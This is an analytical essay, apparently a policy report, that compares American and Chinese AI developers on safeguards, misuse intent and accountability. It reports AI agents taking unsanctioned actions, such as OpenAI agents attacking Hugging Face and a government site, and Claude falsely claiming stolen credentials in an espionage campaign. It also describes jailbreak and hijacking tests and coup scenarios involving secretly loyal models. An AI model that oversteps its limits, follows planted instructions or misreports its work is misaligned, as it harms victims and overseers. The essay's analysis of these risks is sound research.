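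Milder versions of this mismatch already occur. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports a pilot in which Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related requests to 27 models. Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic's Claude ranked safest. Yet a Claude model took most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's live-internet tests in July 2026. The two tests may have used different Claude models, but Anthropic's good record on refusals clearly did not guarantee that its agents would behave well.

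In a jailbreak, the harmful aim comes from the user, though the model could also be called misaligned because its developer trained it to refuse. By contrast, nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and refusing harmful requests from users more reliably would not have stopped them.

Refusals also reveal little about what a developer would do with its own model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared a Chinese model with American ones that had their system-level safeguards switched off. These safeguards are filters that work alongside the model and add to its trained refusals. Switching them off is sensible when measuring ability, but it also shows that the limits on the public version are optional. A company could restrict the public version and still give its government one with fewer limits. Refusals also give no court or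 parliament any power over the developer, however reliable they are.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek

The best-known comparison comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation that compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with the American models GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI and Opus 4 from Anthropic.

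NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports a test of whether models refuse overtly malicious requests combined with a common jailbreak. Even R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

NIST's summary does not give the number of requests. Even if there were only 30, as in a later CAISI test, chance would typically move each percentage by about five points, far too little to explain an 86-point gap.

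A difference in how CAISI ran the models could explain more of the gap in how easily they were hacked. Ticong (2025) writes in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran all the models from their weights instead of through the companies' own services. That is plausible for DeepSeek but hard to believe for GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights are not public. If CAISI used those two through their developers' services, the services may have added filters that the DeepSeek models lacked.

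CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow the planted instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away users' login details. A hijacked agent fails to protect its user as well as the public, but the harmful aim again comes from an outsider.

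CAISI has a stake in how American and Chinese models compare. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and its work includes strengthening American leadership in AI. The commerce secretary responded to the results by declaring that "American AI dominates". CAISI itself was more careful, warning that the measurements have "methodological limitations", according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. One reaction in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) combined the finding that Chinese models are easier to subvert with the finding that they repeat Communist Party narratives. The second finding is about political influence on a model's answers, and a model could have either fault without the other.

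### Earlier and later tests

Other testers have found the same weakness in DeepSeek's models. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 jailbreak prompts on the original R1 in early 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that the model blocked none of them. More than a year later, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 100% of harmful requests made directly, but jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time.

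A refusal rate means little without the conditions of the test. V4 Pro's rate ranges from perfect to almost zero depending on those conditions, so DeepSeek and a critic could truthfully report opposite results. Struppek and colleagues give no figures for American models, so their result is evidence of a weakness in V4 Pro but not of a gap between countries. CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro that spring covered capability and cost, not safeguards.

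Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026, which found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models did. Anthropic gives no figures, so readers cannot compare the gap with the one for R1-0528.

The most detailed later comparison, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), found more mixed results. CAISI sent each model 30 malicious cyber requests, first without a jailbreak and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, refused most of the requests both with and without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so some of the successful ones may have been of little use to an attacker. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, but tailored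 attacks worked on it more often than on closed American models.

GLM-5.2 did worse on other tests. It never refused any of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. The American models again had an advantage, because CAISI tested them with their system-level safeguards on and ran the Chinese models without any. The results are therefore a fair comparison of what a user could get from each model, but a poor one of how well the developers trained them.

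Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks or carry out offensive operations. The American models had their filters off, so the results compare the models' abilities but not how often they refuse. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. An American model that helped one attacker in ten could therefore do more damage than a weaker Chinese model that helped every attacker.

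The details of a test can also greatly change the result. In Hadley's pilot, compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the testers changed the reason given for a request but not its technical content. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning and autonomous operations. About 15% of all responses began with a warning or refusal and then supplied the content. Ubicloud, a cloud company that promotes an added layer of safeguards, found that open-weight models sometimes refuse in the visible answer but include the forbidden material in their written reasoning. These responses pass a benchmark that grades only the visible answer.

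### Skill, effort or open weights

Chinese models thus seem to have weaker safeguards on average, though safeguards vary widely between companies and topics. How soon a developer could improve depends on why its safeguards are weak. One that lacks the skill may need years, while one that has not made the effort could start next month. A developer may also have chosen to publish its weights and accept the consequences.

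Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation for Chinese developers in general. GLM-5.2 did well on malicious cyber requests, and in Hadley's pilot the Chinese company MiniMax came close behind Claude and Falcon3. Ticong also reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a version of R1 that Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. If that is even roughly right, Chinese engineers knew how to protect a DeepSeek model much better than DeepSeek had. DeepSeek itself may still be short of people with that skill.

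In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford attributes the problem to DeepSeek spending less on safety training than its American rivals, a gap he calls a resource issue. DeepSeek knew about the problem. According to the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, DeepSeek's own technical papers show that jailbreaks worked up to three times as often on its model as on equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek said that a "risk control system" had solved this, but the China Media Project then tested the model on DeepSeek's website and still obtained instructions for making drugs and weapons.

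A company that leaves a known weakness in place for more than a year seems not to have tried hard enough to fix it, but it may have tried and failed. If Hartford is right about resources, the tighter export controls Anthropic proposes could make the problem worse. Anthropic says Chinese developers are short of chips, and tighter controls would leave them with even less computing power to divide between safety training and everything else.

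Open weights could be part of the explanation. The developer of an open-weight model cannot force other people to run its filters, so a test of the weights alone shows the model with less protection. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Struppek and colleagues and the China Media Project both tested DeepSeek's models on the company's own services, where DeepSeek could add filters.

The American results also suggest that a model with published weights can refuse far more requests than R1-0528 did. One of CAISI's four American models, gpt-oss, has open weights. If the 8% figure is a simple average over all four, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused everything. Hartford, however, says that the larger version of gpt-oss is very easy to jailbreak, and NIST's summary does not give the separate figures that could settle this.

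Open weights also let users strip out a model's refusals. CAISI tested no models altered in this way, and says that its results for open-weight models are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them. Hadley's pilot included two altered models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users will lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, but highly motivated attackers remain a concern. A developer can repair a closed model after someone finds a new jailbreak, but can't repair copies of an open model on other people's computers.

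Researchers are trying to make safeguards that survive such changes. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reports safeguards that could withstand hundreds of steps of further training. But *Beyond the Binary* (2026) still describes such work as early-stage, and Hadley knows of no open-weight developer that has convincingly demonstrated a solution. A developer that publishes a powerful model today therefore accepts a known risk. It may have good reasons. Hadley supports open models because they give users privacy, lower costs and independence from a few large companies. If the developer understood the risk and thought the benefits were greater, it would be a mistake to call the decision incompetent.

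Chinese developers may not be entirely free to decide whether to publish their models' weights. The China Media Project notes that open-source technology has been part of national strategy since the 2021 five-year plan, and thinks this makes abandoning it impossible. That is too strong if Anthropic is right that Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models to themselves, though Moonshot published K3's weights in July 2026.

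### Tests that could separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts different results from comparisons that testers could run.

| Comparison | If skill is lacking | If effort is lacking | If open weights are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese open-weight models without added filters | Chinese models do worse | Chinese models do worse | Little or no gap |
| A Chinese developer's own service and its bare weights | Both are weak | Both are weak | The service is much stronger |
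| The same jailbreaks on weapons and on politically sensitive topics | Refusals fail on both | Refusals fail mainly on weapons | No particular difference |

The open-weight comparison should match models by size and release date, since newer and larger models may have had more safety training. It should also include several developers from each country, because a comparison of only gpt-oss and R1-0528 would reflect differences between OpenAI and DeepSeek more than differences between the United States and China.

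Political topics could help show whether a Chinese developer's weak safeguards come from a lack of skill or a lack of effort, because Chinese developers have strong reasons to make censorship work. If the same jailbreaks got a model to explain a weapon but not to discuss a censored subject, its developer would evidently know how to make refusals withstand jailbreaks and would have given weapons a lower priority. If the jailbreaks worked on both, a lack of skill would be more likely.

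CAISI's existing political tests do not settle this. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. But agreeing with a talking point is different from refusing to answer, and a model can pick up opinions from its training data without its developer trying to censor it. The difference between the languages does suggest that testers should try both topics in both languages, because a developer may put most of its work on safeguards into the language its regulators read.

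### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Besides relying on refusals, a developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts. When the China Media Project tried one of its jailbreaks on ChatGPT, OpenAI closed the project's accounts. Nobody can do this for a model that an attacker has downloaded.

Such monitoring detected an espionage campaign in 2025 but did not prevent every break-in. That November, Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude Code, its tool for programmers, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September, then banned the accounts and notified victims and the authorities. It called the group GTG-1002 and said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it.

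The attackers' spying campaign got past the safeguards of Anthropic, an American developer, so it counts against the company's protection from misuse by outsiders. It is not evidence of misalignment, because Claude was helping its users do what they wanted. Some of Claude's mistakes even hindered them. Anthropic said that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, so a more reliable model would have helped the attackers more.

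Anthropic deserves credit for detecting the campaign, although the attackers had already broken into some of their targets. But monitoring customers is a different task from monitoring its own tests, and in 2026 the company was slow to notice break-ins by its own models. It also deserves credit for disclosing an embarrassing failure, which made it easier for others to judge the company. Still, Anthropic decided what to publish, and a forum that could hold it to account would need the power to demand what it left out.

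If the attribution to China is right, it supports the claim that the Chinese government is willing to use AI to spy on foreign organisations. Anthropic holds most of the evidence and campaigns for tougher policies towards China, so confirmation from a government or an independent security firm would be valuable. Even if the attribution were certain, it would not be evidence about how DeepSeek or Moonshot trains its models, since the attackers used an American model.

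That choice of tool also weakens the argument that an American lead protects against Chinese espionage. If a Chinese state group can use the best American model through ordinary accounts, a wider lead may give the group a better model to misuse. The lead protects the group's targets only to the extent that American developers can keep such groups out or catch them before they do much harm.

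## What the developer and its government will use AI for

Keeping outsiders away from a model does not stop its developer, or the government the developer serves, from using it to do harm. Their willingness to do so is called misuse intent, and it can exist before they have a plan. For example, a government can be willing to spy on its opponents long before any official has drawn up a programme for it.

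It also matters whose disposition we are judging. A company's directors decide what to build and whom to sell it to. The present government can buy the model or press the company to cooperate. A later owner or ruler may inherit tools built for other purposes. The safer-hands argument usually relies on evidence about the people in charge now, even though the lead it is used to justify is meant to outlast them.

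Governments can also override a company's intentions. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work, so DeepSeek might have to help even if its directors were unwilling. In the United States, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened in February 2026 to use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing defence supplies, to make Anthropic provide its models without the limits the company wanted.

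### Weak and strong evidence of intent

Stated aims are the weakest evidence of how AI will be used, because promising good behaviour is easy. Contract terms are somewhat better, since a court can enforce them, but the company that wrote them may be unable to check whether its customer follows them. A purchase shows that somebody would pay for a capability, but not how they will use it. Police, for example, can use the same cameras to find a lost child or to follow a dissident. Observed conduct is stronger evidence, because it shows what a government was willing to do at least once.

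The best evidence of what a developer or government intends is how it acted when restraint meant giving something up. A company that refuses a large customer after being told exactly what it will lose is probably sincere, whereas one that turns down a surveillance contract it could never have won has shown nothing. Bad intent can be judged the same way, because a government that continues a programme of repression despite sanctions evidently wants it badly.

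### The Chinese state

The evidence about Xinjiang, home of the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, is mostly about what the authorities have done. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that police there used with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that picks out people for investigation. The app directed officers towards people who used too much electricity or avoided their front door, and it treated 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious. According to a leaked government bulletin, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and detained another 706. Beijing describes the policy as counterterrorism and job training.

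Surveillance of this kind extends beyond Xinjiang. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared records of local unrest across China with government orders for facial recognition. Local governments bought more of the technology after protests, and the purchases seem to have reduced later protests. The companies that won the contracts also later developed more software, so government spending on repression helped to fund technical progress.

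None of this involved large language models, the kind of AI that DeepSeek and Anthropic build. For those models, the clearest evidence of the government's intent is its rules. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion. A 2024 technical standard calls for developers to test each model on at least 500 questions it should refuse, and for the model to refuse at least 95% of them. Any company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public is legally required to follow these rules. The political slant that CAISI measured in Moonshot's model may therefore be good evidence of what the government wants but very little evidence of what Moonshot wants.

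Military purchases are weaker evidence about developers than they seem. In October 2025, Reuters reported that it had found a dozen tenders issued that year by Chinese army bodies that mentioned DeepSeek's models, and one that mentioned Alibaba's. But DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the army can use its models without asking the company. In June, a senior American official had told Reuters that DeepSeek willingly helps China's military and intelligence services. If true, that would be evidence about the company itself, but the official was anonymous and the public cannot check the claim.

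Chinese companies also sell surveillance technology abroad. Feldstein (2019), in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, counted 63 countries with AI surveillance technology from Chinese suppliers and 32 with technology from American ones. He did not try to separate legitimate policing from abuse, and he found such systems in a larger share of advanced democracies than of closed autocracies. A later study by several of the *AI-tocracy* economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese facial recognition in years of domestic unrest. It found no similar bias towards such buyers in American exports.

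There is a strong case against the Chinese government, particularly because of how it treats its own citizens. The main objection to individual Chinese developers is that they cannot refuse the government's demands.

### The United States under the same tests

American agencies use AI for war and espionage too. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and that the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul, citing Al Jazeera, says in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* that American forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The military also used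 Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC.

Every large state equips its army, so purchases alone probably reveal little about what the army will do. If tenders that mention DeepSeek were evidence that China intends to misuse AI, a $200 million agreement for Claude would be evidence that the United States does too. Someone who thinks the American purchases are harmless and the Chinese ones sinister must be relying on other evidence about the two governments.

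Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive hacking. Anthropic also criticises the CCP for hacking foreign governments, and a Chinese state group is accused of using Claude to do this in the GTG-1002 campaign. The targets and purposes may differ in ways that matter morally, but Anthropic does not object to a state breaking into foreign computers as such.

Immigration enforcement is a closer parallel to Chinese surveillance. In April 2025 the immigration agency ICE gave the software company Palantir a contract of about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps officials choose whom to deport and track whether they have left. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department planned to use AI to find foreign students whose social media posts appeared to support Hamas and cancel their visas. Critics of China object to similar uses of software to find people by their opinions.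 The scale and penalties are very different from those in Xinjiang, however, and neither programme is evidence about the intentions of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic unless their models are involved.

For years the National Security Agency collected the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk, and successive administrations regarded this as lawful. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute the government relied on had never authorised it, and Congress replaced the programme. This matters for any contract that lets a government use AI for every "lawful" purpose, because the government is the first to decide what counts as lawful.

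### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The argument over such a contract became the most informative public test so far of an AI developer's intentions, and it also provided evidence about the government involved.

Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its terms for the public. Besides hacking, they permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would attack without a human deciding to. According to Judge Lin's order, Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

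In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei gave the reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

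On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and called the concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either force it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act or declare it a supply chain risk, a label that the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is essential to the military and the second implies that it is a danger.

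Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on non-military work. The formal designation followed on March 3. On March 4 Michael, whose memo had justified the designation, emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

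Michael argued in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later dropped that argument, because Anthropic cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and argued instead that the company might supply a tampered update. Michael also complained that the military would have to call Anthropic for permission whenever it needed an exception to a prohibition, which he said the company's leaders had told him in December. An officer could reasonably object to phoning a supplier during a battle, but the Pentagon could have solved that problem by choosing another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the change.

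### Two courts, opposite results

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the government had used two different laws.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court (Judge Lin) | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (three judges) |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the government's measures | April 8: left the designation in force |
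| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by 2 to 1 |
| Retaliation for Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |

Lin found that the government had acted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it, and had no real basis for believing that the company would sabotage its models. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin objected to punishment that went far beyond changing suppliers, but did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic.

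In April, judges in Washington refused to block the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that they weighed the possible financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of the military's AI supply during a war. In September, the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the law is concerned with "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and they thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would build in more refusals. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation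 Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the court also relied on past instances in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her as writing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her reading seems better as policy, whatever the statute requires, because counting an openly declared limit as manipulation would make a developer with firm principles a greater supply risk than one with none.

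The two rulings can both stand because they concern different designations. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the Washington ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports its argument that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on November 18, as Foretek reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case,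 because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

### What each side's conduct reveals

Anthropic's refusal is the strongest kind of evidence, because a company that cared only about sales would probably have signed. Anthropic knew about the threatened penalty before it refused, and it later told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

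The refusal had some commercial advantages, though. Anthropic sells itself as the careful developer, and it might have lost customers and staff by giving way. Michael accused it of using the negotiations for publicity. The damage was also bearable, partly because Lin blocked the broadest measures, and Anthropic completed a record stock market listing in November. But nobody could have been sure of that in February, so the refusal still deserves considerable weight.

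The evidence suggests that Anthropic's restraint is fairly narrow. The company gave up most of its restrictions under pressure, and Amodei said that it had never objected to any particular military operation. The prohibition on surveillance protects Americans, but not Venezuelans or Iranians. The prohibition on autonomous warfare would protect foreigners as well, but Amodei defended it mainly on the ground that Claude was not yet reliable enough, an objection that could lapse when Claude improves. Only the objection to mass surveillance is clearly about what Anthropic thinks a government should not do even with a reliable AI.

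OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI said that its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance, but Amodei told his staff that the promised protections were "safety theater". Outsiders would need the full contracts, and some knowledge of how the Pentagon behaves under them, to decide who was right or to rank the two companies by their dealings with the Pentagon.

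The government's conduct is harder to interpret. According to WFMD, a local radio station, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, it could have accepted both prohibitions without changing its plans. Its refusal is some evidence that it wanted to keep the option open. But Hegseth gave another explanation at the time. A military that lets one supplier set rules for its operations may soon find others doing the same, and officials could object to that on principle without wanting to spy on anyone. The dispute therefore doesn't establish that the Pentagon intended to use AI for mass surveillance.

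It is better evidence of how the administration treats a company that opposes it. The two courts disagreed on this too, because the Washington majority rejected the claim of retaliation. Lin's finding on motive seems more persuasive, because she had Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, which attacked Anthropic's ideology at length, and Michael's friendly email the day after the designation. Trying to cripple a critic is a misuse of state power, though not of AI, and it should lower confidence in any promise that the same officials would never use AI against their critics.

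### Amodei's limits for democracies

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published a month before the break, Amodei set out his view of how far governments should go. He asks the reader to imagine powerful AI as a country of 50 million geniuses in a datacentre. One of the five dangers he lists is that a dictator or a "rogue corporate actor" would use such AI to seize power. The tools he fears most are fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda, and AI that plans strategy for a state.

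He argues that democracies need powerful AI to defend themselves against autocracies, and should use it in every way except those that would make them resemble their opponents. He would therefore forbid them to use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own people. For autonomous weapons and strategic planning, he asks for great care and strict oversight instead of a ban, because both have legitimate uses in defence. The position he took with the Pentagon in February was consistent with this, but the essay is not independent evidence of his sincerity, because he was already negotiating with Michael when he published it.

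Amodei includes AI companies among the possible culprits because they control huge datacentres and know better than anyone how to use their models. Some also have products that reach hundreds of millions of people every day, which they could use to manipulate their customers. Companies are less dangerous than states for now because they lack a state's legitimacy and armed forces.

His essay is more cautious about democracies than *2028*, which leaves the rules for AI to elected governments. Anthropic published *2028* less than three months after the US government had tried to exclude the company from government business. Anthropic could fairly reply that it was defending a political system and not one administration, but an American lead would put the most capable models within reach of whichever administration held office.

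### How a small group could take power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, explains how the tools that protect a democracy from foreign autocrats could help someone at home end it. Its starting point is that nobody can seize or hold a country alone. A leader needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many soldiers were slow to obey, which helped parliament meet and overturn the decree within hours.

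AI could remove this protection if it became able to do those people's jobs. The report describes three ways in which that could help a small group:

- A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally and not to the constitution.
- Somebody inside a developer could train models to be secretly loyal to him. If those models then helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, and an army that bought them would not know whom they served.
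- A few people could have sole access to the most capable models, and use them to plan a coup, hack their opponents or design weapons while everyone else relied on weaker AI.

Sole access is the most awkward of these for the safer-hands argument. The wide lead that Anthropic wants for a few American companies would keep the best models from the CCP, but it would also leave fewer people able to match a president or chief executive who abused those models.

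The argument is about what AI could make possible and gives no evidence that any particular leader wants a coup. Coups in rich, long-established democracies have been very rare, and today's AI cannot run an army or a civil service. A defender of the American lead can also point out that the CCP already rules without competitive elections, so AI could strengthen its control immediately, without a coup. But the risk of a coup in the US still counts against the American lead, because a larger lead increases that risk.

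Davidson and colleagues think governments and developers can reduce the risk of AI-enabled coups without giving up AI. They recommend that military AI refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, that independent experts check models for secret loyalties, and that developers share powerful capabilities among several institutions. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes the refusals harder to adopt in the United States. If the Pentagon may blacklist a company for training refusals into its models, a developer that trains its models to refuse to support a coup also risks being blacklisted, unless the military asks for that refusal.

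### Harm at home and harm abroad

People who prefer American AI to Chinese AI often reason from how the two governments treat their own citizens. That is the right place for an American to start, but it is at best indirect evidence for most of the world's population, who are citizens of neither country.

How free a country is at home has some connection to how it treats people abroad. A government that jails its own critics may be readier to threaten critics abroad, and China has pressured exiles by detaining their relatives. But the restraints on American governments mainly protect Americans. Foreigners cannot vote out a president who bombs them, and American law lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners overseas without an individual warrant. Anthropic's terms similarly allowed foreign intelligence work but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans. A country can therefore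 be far freer at home than its rival and still do more harm in a given year to people elsewhere.

Opinion polls suggest that many people outside the United States do not share the American view of who is safer. In Gallup's 2025 polling across more than 130 countries, median approval was 36% for China's leadership and 31% for that of the United States.

These figures do not prove that China is less harmful. Gallup's question is not about AI, and people may approve of a government because it builds roads or because their own press never criticises it. The median also gives a small country the same weight as India. But anyone who claims that the world would be safer if the United States led in AI should expect many people in other countries to disagree, and should offer them evidence about how the United States treats foreigners.

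In 2024 the United States was ahead by 39% to 32%. By 2025 it had a new president but nearly the same political system. If those opinions even roughly reflect real conduct, a judgment about American intent can go out of date within a single election cycle, which is far shorter than the period over which a lead in AI would matter. Approval ratings cannot show whether a world led by either state would be better in the long run.

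### Intent and obedience

Even good evidence about intent shows only what people want from an AI system, not what the system will do. In the argument over Claude, both sides said its behaviour was uncertain. Amodei thought it too unreliable for autonomous warfare. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "black box".

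A signed promise never to spy on citizens would not make the model more predictable, and neither would a long record of keeping such promises. A well-meaning government could give an AI system a purely defensive task, and the system could attack a hospital's network while carrying it out, much as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face when nobody at OpenAI wanted them to.

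## Answering to courts, press and voters

People with good intentions make mistakes, leave their jobs and change their minds. The third claim in the safer-hands argument, political accountability, concerns whether anyone outside the developer can then demand an explanation and act on the answer.

### An actor, a forum and consequences

The definition of accountability used here comes from Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. He was studying the European Union, whose critics often said that it lacked accountability without saying exactly what was missing. Bovens complained that the word had come to cover almost anything good about a government, and he narrowed it to a relationship between a forum and an actor, the person or organisation that must answer to it. The relationship counts as accountability if four things are true:

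1. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum.
2. The forum can ask questions and challenge the answers.
3. The forum can pass judgement, favourable or not.
4. The actor may face consequences.

The obligation can be informal, and so can the consequences. Bovens counts fines and vetoes as consequences, but also having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself; an ombudsman, for example, can expose a fault and leave parliament to act on it. But consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only handing out information.

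This leaves open who is entitled to be the forum. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) describes two answers. In the delegation model, powerful people answer to those who gave them their power, and in the participation model, they answer to those their actions affect. The World Bank's officers think they are accountable because they answer to the states that set the bank up, while campaigners think the bank is unaccountable because it does not answer to the poor people who live with its policies. Both are right about whom the bank answers to, so agreeing that it needs "more accountability" would not settle their argument.

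The debate about AI has the same split. An American developer could be fully accountable to its investors, American courts and American voters, and still owe no explanation to an Australian whose government's website its agents broke into. Anyone who calls a developer accountable should therefore specify who it is accountable to.

Grant and Keohane also require both sides to recognise the forum's authority and standards, so coercion alone does not count as accountability. American limits on chip exports may restrain Chinese developers, but they do not hold those developers to account, because nobody in China accepts that DeepSeek must answer to the US Department of Commerce.

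### Transparency, good conduct and party supervision

Bovens treats transparency as a precondition for accountability, because a forum needs information. Companies often offer it as if it were accountability itself, but publishing something does not oblige anyone to answer questions about it. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI released a framework for reporting incidents, along with six previously undisclosed examples of misalignment. OpenAI wrote the framework and chose the examples, which did not include a break-in at an Australian government website that the company had documented internally by August 12. OpenAI may have had a decent reason to omit it, since the Australians were still investigating, but readers of the six examples could not have known that anything was missing.

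Accountability is different from good conduct. A developer can behave well without answering to anyone, and the people it answers to can approve of bad conduct, as voters sometimes do. Accountability makes it more likely that somebody will notice and punish a fault, if those people regard it as one.

Supervision by a ruling party is harder to classify. The Chinese Communist Party's disciplinary bodies can summon a company director who is a party member, question him, condemn him and end his career. This can meet all four of Bovens's conditions, and he explicitly allows a superior to be a forum. In a parliamentary democracy, civil servants answer to ministers, ministers to parliament, and members of parliament to voters. But in China the chain ends with the party's leaders, because no election or court can remove them.

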